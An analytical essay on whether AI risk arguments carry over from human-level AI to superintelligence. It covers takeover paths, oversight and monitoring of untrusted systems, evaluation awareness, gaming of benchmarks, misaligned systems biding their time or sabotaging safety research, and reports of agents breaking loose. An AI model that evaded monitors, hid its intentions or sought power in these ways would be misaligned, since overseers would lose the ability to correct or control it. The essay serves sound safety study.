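This argument shows that a system does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous. But it assumes that a great many AI systems would work together against people, whether companies had deployed them or a single escaped system had copied itself. They would also need people for some time after they rebelled, because if they wiped out humanity before robots could maintain power stations and make chips, they would soon lose their own computers.

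### Winning with better plans and technology

A superintelligence might not need a large population to overpower humanity. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The system would gain it through what he calls cognitive superpowers. As Cold Takes summarises them, these would let the system improve itself, break into computers worldwide, manipulate people, make a fortune, and design weapons that are cheap to build but strong enough to defeat any army. It would also plan well enough to avoid any attempt that people could detect and stop.

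Overpowering humanity through greater intelligence is in one respect easier than doing so through greater numbers, because a single system has no accomplices to betray it. But the superhuman abilities it would need have to be possible, and the system has to acquire them before anyone interferes.

Genewein and colleagues list some limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Signals cannot travel faster than light, computation uses energy, and no program can solve certain mathematical problems. Most of these limits offer people little protection, since a system could stay well within all of them and still be far more capable than any army's planners.

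Limits on prediction are more helpful to humanity. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors keep growing. If they doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about 20 days. If wars and elections are similar, a superintelligence could not plan a takeover the way a chess program plans many moves ahead. It would have to adapt as it went, which would give its opponents more chances to notice what it was doing.

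Experiments and construction also take time. If a new weapon would take people ten years to develop, including two years of tests that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking would leave a two-year project. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that good simulations can replace some experiments, and that researchers with almost unlimited time to think would choose the remaining ones extremely well. They also point out that slow fields do not hold back fast ones, so a century's worth of technological progress could happen within a decade even if medicine hardly advanced. They multiply the research effort this would require by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, and still expect AI to supply far more than enough.

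That tenfold allowance is a guess, and no amount of research effort helps if a step cannot be hurried. Their point about fast and slow fields also has mixed implications for a takeover. A superintelligence that needed one particular weapon would have to wait for the slowest step in making it. But if it had many ways to win, it could choose one that needed few experiments. Hacking is probably the best candidate, because an attacker can build and test the tools entirely on computers.

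As Genewein and colleagues say, it is hard to infer from general limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular thing, such as curing ageing. The same is true of taking over the world. The known limits make an instant takeover unlikely, but they rule out very little over several years.

### How far superior intelligence goes

Grace doubts that being cleverer than any one person is much of an advantage. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The American owes this power to knowledge that other people accumulated and to the economy around him. A newly built AI could get much of that knowledge by reading, but it might still have little power if it had no money, legal rights or position.

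A system slightly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would not necessarily invent things that nobody else could. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Grace argues that such a system would be a valuable colleague on a project like that, but not a substitute for the whole project.

Grace's argument is strong for the systems Grace has in mind, which are only somewhat more capable than the best human. It is much weaker for an ASI in Genewein and colleagues' sense, which by definition outperforms tens of thousands of experts working together. Grace accepts that the total amount of intellectual work matters, and that AI systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could take over. But part of the argument still applies to such systems, because they would need materials as well as intelligence.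 Most of the people on the Manhattan Project were building and running factories, and a superintelligence that might have designed the bomb in days would still have needed the enriched uranium.

Grace also questions whether intelligence tends to beat other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Grace argues that human differences in intelligence can be large, in response to the possible objection that they are too small to tell us much about a superintelligence. In chess, for example, the gap between the best and worst players is comparable to the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

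Chess only partly supports the claim that greater intelligence would be enough to overpower humanity. The better player nearly always wins, but chess players start with equal pieces, and an AI would start with almost none. A grandmaster can start without a queen and still beat a beginner, but cannot win without any pieces. We do not know how large a handicap a superintelligence could overcome, but it would probably face a smaller one if people kept giving it money, machines and access.

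The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that discussions of superintelligence focus on the wrong quantity. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they divide intelligence into capability and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They expect people and organisations to keep most of this power, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They call AI a "normal technology", which their guide on AI as Normal Technology describes as the very weak claim that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies.

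They also doubt that AI will be much better than people at some of the skills a takeover would require. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the remaining error in these tasks is unavoidable, which leaves little room for improvement.

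AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Earlier apparent limits on forecasting turned out to be too low. In 1980, someone looking for the best possible forecasters might have picked professional pundits. By 2010, they would have picked Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters", ordinary people with exceptional records, and more recently, teams of superforecasters with statistical tools.

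That is a good reason not to assume a ceiling at the human level. It does not show how far abilities could rise above that level, and AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may have relatively little room to improve. But a takeover might not need superhuman forecasting or persuasion. Some people already join cults or fall for scams, so a system that was only as persuasive as a human could find accomplices by approaching enough people.

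The argument has a real gap, because an AI can be capable without having power. It can know exactly how to run a factory and have no factory. However, people may give AI power because doing so is profitable. AI Futures Project notes that eager adopters matter more than cautious ones, and that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with AI companies in 2025. A sufficiently capable system could also steal or buy access. The power of a human-level AI therefore depends mostly on what people allow, but people's ability to stop an AI from taking power matters more as it surpasses that level.

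### Safeguards that may stop working

Many companies and governments will have powerful AI, which might keep people safe by preventing any one system from dominating. This protects against a single rogue system as long as the others are close behind it. If the number of AI copies grows 25-fold a year, a developer with a six-month lead has five times as many copies as its rival, while at 5-fold growth it has only about twice as many. A fivefold advantage may not be decisive if the rival can still retaliate.

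Karnofsky objects that a balance of power between AI systems does not help people if the systems share goals that conflict with people's and cooperate against them. The outcome then depends on how strong the AI systems together are compared with humanity. This objection assumes cooperation, which is not guaranteed, because systems with different goals would also be rivals. At human level, each system would also have reasons to want human allies, because people control territory, factories and weapons. Superintelligent rivals might still keep one another in check once people had nothing left to offer them, but that balance might not protect people, just as peace between great powers has often been bad for the small countries they divided between them.

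Trade could give AI systems a reason to keep people around. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a robot can make 100 chairs or 50 meals an hour, and a person can make one chair or two meals. The robot gives up two chairs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only half a chair. If they trade one meal for one chair, the person can cook for an hour and get two chairs instead of making one. The robot gets each meal for one chair instead of two.

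So there would be work for people, but the principle does not say how well it would pay. If the robot costs $1 an hour to run, it makes meals for 2 cents each, ingredients aside. Nobody would then pay the person more than 4 cents for an hour's cooking. In general, when an employer can choose either one, the highest possible wage is

$$w = \frac{h}{a}\,c$$

where $h$ is what the person produces in an hour, $a$ is what the AI produces in an hour, and $c$ is the cost of an hour of the AI's time.

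| AI's output compared with the person's | Cost of an hour of AI | Highest wage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $100 | $100 |
| The same | $1 | $1 |
| 25 times as much | $100 | $4 |
| 25 times as much | $1 | 4 cents |

The best hope for wages is that computing power stays scarce. If AI systems can be used for much more valuable work than cooking, an hour of their time will be expensive and people will earn more for cooking. But if the cost of running a human-level system fell tenfold a year, it would go from $100 an hour to $1 in two years. So even without superintelligence, wages could fall below what people need to live on. Some jobs would be exempt because customers want a human to do them, and people with land or shares would have another income.

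Both that other income and trade itself depend on somebody enforcing property rights. The robot would gain from buying the meals because of comparative advantage, but without that enforcement it might simply take the kitchen. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed a bargain in which AI systems get basic rights to own property and make contracts, so that they have something to lose from a conflict with people.

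This could work well with human-level systems, since courts and police could hold them to the bargain. But it would also have a drawback. Part of Grace's case for optimism is that AI systems will have no wages or property of their own, and Karnofsky thinks they would need to find a safe place to run their servers. A right to own property would let AI systems get both legally.

A bargain with a superintelligence would be hard to enforce. It would make peace more attractive, but if the system could take everything with almost no chance of failure, peace would have to be worth nearly as much to it as taking over. Several superintelligences might want property law to govern their dealings with each other, and might let it keep protecting people because changing it wasn't worth the trouble. They could also write new rules that excluded people. Human societies with elaborate property law have often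 refused to apply it to the people whose land they were taking.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

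People's losses of economic and political power would reinforce each other. People now use their votes to restrain companies, and their economic importance gives governments a reason to listen. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could ignore unemployed citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Those citizens would then find it harder to get the government to tax the companies or slow the automation. This could happen without anyone intending it, because each company and government would be trying to keep up with its competitors.

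People could see that they were losing control to AI and vote to stop it. They would still own the companies at first, and a democracy can tax and redistribute without needing its citizens as workers. That may be enough if they act early, but some handovers of control are hard to reverse, and people have already made some very dangerous ones. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives the example of Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union designed to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if its leaders were killed.

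Gradual disempowerment could begin with AI systems at about human level, or even below it in some jobs. Superintelligence would make disempowerment more complete, because people would have even less to contribute. Whether people were still in charge would also be harder to tell, since officials might approve recommendations they had no way to judge.

Nielsen, a physicist, thinks an AI takeover is possible but regards it as only one example of the underlying danger, which is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that even a superintelligence that was purely a tool would hugely increase our understanding of the world. Understanding can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and computing and also to nuclear weapons.

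The worst case is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could kill nearly everyone. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies may exist the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks engineered viruses and "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of natural molecules, are plausible candidates. Some people would have used one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse. The police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens.

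If a recipe for ruin exists, the danger depends heavily on how many people can use it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million would do so, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of $N$ people with access would use it is

$$1 - \left(1 - 10^{-8}\right)^{N}$$

If each person with access to a weapon has a one in 100 million chance of using it, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.01% if ten thousand specialists have access, 63% if 100 million people do, and over 99.99% if a billion do. Human-level AI could widen access to weapons that experts already know how to make. Superintelligence could also discover how to make weapons that people would otherwise have taken centuries to invent.

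An AI that refuses dangerous requests would help, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. He cites an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be much more helpful with pandemic agents. For the protection to hold, every developer would have to keep it in place. Nielsen suspects that alignment research may increase the danger overall, because it makes AI more useful and profitable and so speeds up its development.

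That last claim is the least certain, since the effect of faster development depends on whether defences keep up. Nielsen's opponents point out that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and would have superintelligence to help them. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, and Forethought suggests stockpiling protective gear and disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light. Nielsen agrees that such measures matter, but he doubts that institutions can put them in place fast enough, and sees no reason why every weapon should have an equally easy defence.

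If he is right about the danger, the balance of power is a much less attractive safeguard. Spreading superintelligence among many companies and countries makes it harder for any one system or government to dominate the rest, but it also gives more people a chance to find and use a recipe for ruin. Keeping it in a few hands reduces that danger but makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. This conflict is milder with human-level AI, because one group's lead is less likely to be decisive and its systems are less likely to discover a weapon nobody can stop.

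## Whether safety evidence and human oversight carry over

People would not need to overpower a superintelligence if its developers had made it safe. Developers already test and supervise their systems, and much of what they find is reassuring. But this evidence, like the arguments for risk, might not carry over to superintelligence. A method that works on a human-level system could fail on a superintelligence if nobody can check its work.

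### A safety plan for systems up to the 99th percentile

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm. The plan covers systems up to Exceptional AGI (the 99th percentile of skilled adults on Morris and colleagues' scale). It leaves novel risks from superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time to future work.

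The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a system that has the goals they intended. In case that fails, they treat the system as an untrusted insider by limiting what it can access, monitoring what it does, and sending the most suspicious cases to a slower and more expensive check.

Shah and colleagues assume that there is *no human ceiling*, meaning that AI will not stop improving once it matches the most capable people. They looked for a principled argument that it would stop there and found none. In chess, AI passed the best human players long ago. By 2024, the best program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person had reached was 2882. At that difference, the program should win about 98.8% of the time.

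Postponing the problem of superintelligence depends on another assumption, *approximate continuity*, which is that general ability grows fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If it does, developers can test their methods on each new system, find out which ones have stopped working, and prepare for the next few steps, without needing a method that works at every level of ability. The plan can cope with surprises as long as they are rare, affect only a few abilities at a time, and don't take a system from useless to reliable in one step.

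The evidence for continuity is fairly good but not very precise. Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen, who could predict scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points when computing power increased tenfold, so a predicted score of 60% could turn out to be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

Gradual progress in ability could also cause an abrupt change in danger. Suppose a plan for taking control has 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the plan 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but someone who measured only short tasks could still miss a large improvement on long ones. Shah and colleagues point out that the main risks require reliable performance on complex plans, which is reassuring about a system that makes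 a mistake every twenty steps but much less so about a more reliable successor.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Safety assessments of current systems rely heavily on what those systems cannot do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

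If a system is safe because it is weak, the evidence for its safety does not carry over to a strong one. Suppose evaluators can show only that a system has less than a 20% chance of trying to cause a catastrophe. If an attempt would succeed 1% of the time, the risk is below 0.2%. If it would succeed 90% of the time, the risk could be nearly 18%, even though the system's goals are no worse.

Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. Some of them would carry over to superintelligence better than others:

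| Anthropic's claim about its models | How well it would carry over to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Badly, since a superintelligence would probably be very good at acting unnoticed |
| Severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Only if experience with earlier models and training methods still applies |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts | Less well, since the system would be better at defeating safeguards |
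| The threats that Anthropic considered are sufficient | Less well, since the system could find methods that nobody had thought of |

Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if misalignment were unknown and pervasive. It also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, a possibility that the assumption of approximate continuity excludes.

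Even below superintelligence, it is getting harder to show that a system's abilities are limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic partly because Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that the model could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

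In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model still misread some complicated instructions and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

By November, the margin looked thinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close the models were to it because, according to METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the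 evidence METR found most informative.

The November review appeared 113 days after the date it covered. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it roughly doubles in that time. If it grew at ten times that pace, it would increase more than a thousandfold, and the review would describe a badly outdated system.

Evaluators also test how systems behave, but such tests can rule out only fairly common failures. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

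$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If an AI passes 3,000 safety tests in a row, its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. But a superintelligence might make millions of decisions a day, and one failure could cause a catastrophe.

The formula also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. In a March review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, might have weakened the assessment of the model's alignment. Running more tests does not solve this if the system recognises all of them, and a more capable system will probably recognise more. Cotra (2026) adds, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. She thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

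### Judging work that people cannot follow

A system becomes harder to supervise the more its abilities exceed those of its supervisors. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo. In Go, the final score at least shows who played better. But if a superintelligence designed a power grid or an economic policy, people might have to wait years to learn whether the design was good, and a deliberate flaw might never show up in ordinary use.

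Researchers hope to reduce this problem through scalable oversight, in which weaker supervisors, human or AI, judge the work of stronger systems. Shah and colleagues call their version "amplified oversight". In one set-up, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. If one copy makes a subtle mistake, the other has a reason to point it out. Ideally, the judge's verdict would be as good as that of a person who understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think.

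This should work best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, someone who could never factor a very large number can easily check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Computer-checked proofs, like those AI produced in 2026, are an even better case because people can trust them without following them. But people still have to make sure that the theorem means what they think it means, and nobody has a comparable way to check whether a policy will make people better off. Two copies of a misaligned model might also both leave the same flaw unreported.

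Supervisors can also read the reasoning that many current models write out before they act, but this may not last. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a common view among AI safety researchers that alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities.

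OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns tested a simple form of oversight in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no superhuman system to supervise, so a weak model played the part of the human supervisor. It labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a stronger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the stronger model achieved:

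$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The student is the stronger model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

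When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It did better when training encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over its supervisor's. Stronger models recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. On chess puzzles, the share recovered fell as the stronger model became larger relative to a given supervisor.

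A student model can outperform its supervisor because it learned a great deal before it saw the labels, which mainly specify the task. That gives some hope that people could get good work out of systems smarter than themselves. But the strong models in the experiment had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, while a superintelligence would do things nobody had written about. Burns and his co-authors also warned that human mistakes might be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

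Recovering a constant share of the gap would not be enough either, because the shortfall grows with the gap. A student that recovers half of a 10-point gap falls 5 points short of its ceiling, while one that recovers half of a 60-point gap falls 30 points short. Nobody could calculate the share for a real superintelligence, because the calculation requires correct answers.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and his co-authors (2025), considers a supervised system that is actively trying to win. They treat oversight as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger opponent, and measure general ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger player would win an even contest about 91% of the time. They estimated how often oversight would succeed at this gap in four games:

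| Game | Success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. The rates fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

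A simplified version of the model shows why adding more supervisors helps only up to a point. Suppose the supervisor has an advantage worth 400 points, perhaps because it can inspect its opponent's reasoning. If the gap in ability at one link of the chain is $g$, the supervisor succeeds there with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(g-400)/400}}$$

Every link has to hold, so the probabilities multiply. With the total gap divided equally, the chain succeeds this often:

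| Links in the chain | Total gap of 400 points | Total gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

Adding supervisors to the chain makes each step easier but also adds steps that can fail. In this example, doubling the gap lowers the best success rate from 58% to 33%. A larger advantage for the supervisor would help at every step, so giving supervisors better tools may be more useful than adding more of them.

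These figures come from games with fixed rules and are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe. A real supervisor might get many opportunities to catch a system, and catching it once could be enough to expose it. But the system could also make many attempts or wait for the one most likely to succeed.

### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares think that tests on weaker systems leave out the most important case, an AI that is able to overpower humanity. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people can study their mistakes and try again until an AI has that ability. After that, a serious mistake may leave nobody to try again, so alignment methods have to work the first time on such a system.

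Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem of making superintelligence safe to several others that engineers find difficult. Nobody can go and repair a space probe after launch. A nuclear reactor can go wrong faster than its operators can react. In computer security, an intelligent attacker looks for the one flaw that the designers missed. They think superintelligence would combine all these difficulties.

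The argument applies even to methods that developers have used successfully on a hundred weaker systems, because those methods would still have to work the first time on a system that could win. Engineers sometimes succeed in similar circumstances. Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after Apollo 10 had rehearsed almost everything except the final descent. But lunar gravity was the same in the rehearsal as in the landing, while a misaligned AI might behave well in rehearsals because it could not yet win.

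This argument is much weaker for a single human-level system, because people could probably stop it and learn from what happened. The argument could still apply to millions of copies working together, since people might get only one chance to stop them.

If AI ability grows continuously, there may be no single moment when an AI becomes able to take over. The chance that a takeover would succeed might rise from 1% to 5% to 30% over several generations of systems. Some misaligned systems might try too early and fail, especially if they expected their developers to replace them anyway. That would warn people while they could still respond. But a patient system would wait, so the absence of early attempts would not show that later systems were safe.

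Developers would also have to notice warnings and act on them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May 2026, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said little about it publicly until the end of July, and the public learned in August that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. These incidents support both sides to some extent, because people survived the failures and could study them, but learned much of what they did only after the behaviour had spread.

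### Using each generation to secure the next

People might not have to supervise a superintelligence by themselves. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually need to do most of the intellectual work of AI safety. In what they call bootstrapping, an aligned system helps design and align its successor, and does this better than people could. The successor then does the same for the next generation. Each generation has to handle only the next step, so none has to be safe at every level of ability.

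Using AI to help with safety research is probably the most promising answer to the single-attempt argument. It also helps address the problem of speed, since faster progress in AI could bring faster progress in safety research. If AI gives researchers ten times as much help in testing a new system, having a tenth of the time need not mean less preparation. But this works only if developers use enough of that help for safety.

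The bootstrapping chain must start with a system that is actually aligned. Shah and colleagues point out that their second line of defence, which restricts and monitors a possibly misaligned system, does not enable bootstrapping. These measures might stop the system from stealing its own code or attacking a power station, but they cannot make it do its best at alignment research. It could leave out a good idea or recommend a flawed method, and people might not notice because the research would be new to them.

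Even an aligned system could make an honest mistake about how to align its successor. The mistake could be hard to notice because the successor may still perform very well and behave perfectly in every test, whereas a mistake in capability research usually makes a system perform worse than expected. People therefore need ways to check the research itself, and Shah and colleagues think it is increasingly important to make this checking efficient.

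Whether the chain holds depends on whether each generation's ability to align the next improves faster than the task becomes harder. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a failure at any step breaks the chain:

| How the chance of failure changes | Chance that five steps all succeed |
|---|---|
| It halves each time | 91% |
| It stays at 5% | 77% |
| It doubles each time | 8% |

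If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves at each step, the chain has about a 90% chance of holding however many steps it has. If it stays at 5%, the chance of holding falls to 36% after twenty steps. Nobody knows which row is most realistic. The games Engels and his co-authors studied suggest that larger gaps make supervision harder, but the supervisors in those games did not improve by doing years of research between rounds.

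Smaller steps between generations would make failure at each step less likely, and a failure does not have to be permanent. If people or other systems notice that a new generation is misaligned, they can go back to the previous one, as long as the new generation cannot stop them. This is much easier around human level than later, so the early steps probably offer the best chance to find and fix mistakes.

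In their October review, METR's reviewers did not find that current models were misaligned, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. If developers cannot verify that a roughly human-level system is trying to help, they cannot be sure whether its safety research will make later systems more or less safe. Evidence about human-level AI therefore matters a great deal for superintelligence, mostly because human-level systems may help build it.

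### Proofs that nobody can verify every system

Some researchers think verification will remain impossible however much oversight improves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that any algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AI systems will sometimes be wrong, fail to give an answer, or take an impractical amount of time.

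One part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever launch a missile. If one could, then for any program $M$ that cannot launch missiles, someone could write a new program that runs $M$ and then launches a missile. The new program would launch a missile if and only if $M$ finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether $M$ finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every possible $M$.

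Real computers have limited memory, and Gumbau Mezquita cites Melo and co-authors (2025), who argue that restricting AI to finite systems that are guaranteed to stop would make alignment decidable. He accepts that a verifier could in principle check one fixed, finite system. But the check could take far too long, since a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Boris Trakhtenbrot also proved in 1950 that no algorithm can establish every property that holds for all finite systems.

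Self-modification makes the problem harder. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always determine from a system's current safety certificate whether the system will still be safe after its next self-modification. Using a second AI to supervise the first doesn't avoid this, because a supervisor able to audit any general system would itself be a general system that needed verifying.

The theorems seem correct, but they rule out only a general method that works for every system. They do not show that any particular system is unsafe, or that its safety cannot be proved. For example, we can easily prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never launch a missile. Developers can try to build a system whose safety is easy to prove, so they don't have to verify an arbitrary one. The part of the argument that uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem even implies that some systems are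 safe although a given formal framework cannot prove it.

A verifier can also return "safe" only when it has a proof, and "don't know" otherwise. It would never approve an unsafe system, but it would fail to approve some safe ones. Similarly, a self-modifying AI could accept only changes it could prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices. The system would indeed miss some improvements and might fall behind less cautious competitors, but these drawbacks don't prove that safety is impossible.

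A proof that a superintelligence is safe needs an exact definition of "safe", and nobody has one that covers everything people would want from such a system. For example, someone could prove that a system will never send data outside a building without knowing whether its advice is honest.

The undecidability theorems also do not depend on how intelligent a system is. Rice's theorem applies to ordinary programming languages as much as to superintelligence, and people have used unverified software for decades. So undecidability by itself is no reason to think that verification becomes impossible above human level.

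Greater intelligence matters more for another of Gumbau Mezquita's results, which concerns practical checks with limited tests, time or vocabulary. It shows that for every such check that does not reject correct evidence, some sequence of self-modifications passes at every stage even though the system is persistently unsafe. A system that changed at random might never follow such a sequence, but a misaligned superintelligence that understood the check could search for one.

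## How researchers and policymakers treat the step to superintelligence

People who study AI disagree about how much of the argument for the risk of human-level AI carries over to superintelligence. They may disagree about what current systems can do, what will happen next, what the terms mean, or what would count as a good outcome. More evidence could settle only some of these disagreements.

### Where opposing arguments part ways

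*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the source of the disagreement in statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently split each guest's argument into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third combined the results. The premises were present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

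The models then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% of the pairs about jobs. The models identified the root disagreements in the contradictory pairs, meaning those that do not depend on another disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
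|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are therefore about what will happen or what causes what. Much of this disagreement concerns the step to superintelligence. A leading pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers used, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. A leading optimistic argument, which 10 speakers used, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Someone could accept everything the pessimists say about how a superintelligence would behave and still be an optimist because they do not expect one soon.

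Koçak and colleagues also compared individual speakers, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. Their first root disagreement is whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements follow from it. They also disagree on whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technologies applies to an irreversible failure.

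According to the models' summary, LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both could be true, just as the risks of air travel are manageable even though nobody can guarantee that no airliner will crash. The conclusions conflict only if a single failure would be irreversible, so whether we could recover from a failure may matter more to this dispute than speed does.

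The method has weaknesses. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker never stated, though two people checked a sample of 200 arguments. Podcast guests are also not a random sample of experts, and some spoke years before current systems existed. Still, an earlier project gives the overall diagnosis some independent support. It brought experts with opposing views together over several months, and few of them changed their minds. It also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal models.

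### What surveys of researchers measure

The best-known survey of AI researchers is by the research group AI Impacts, which received 2,778 responses in 2023. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

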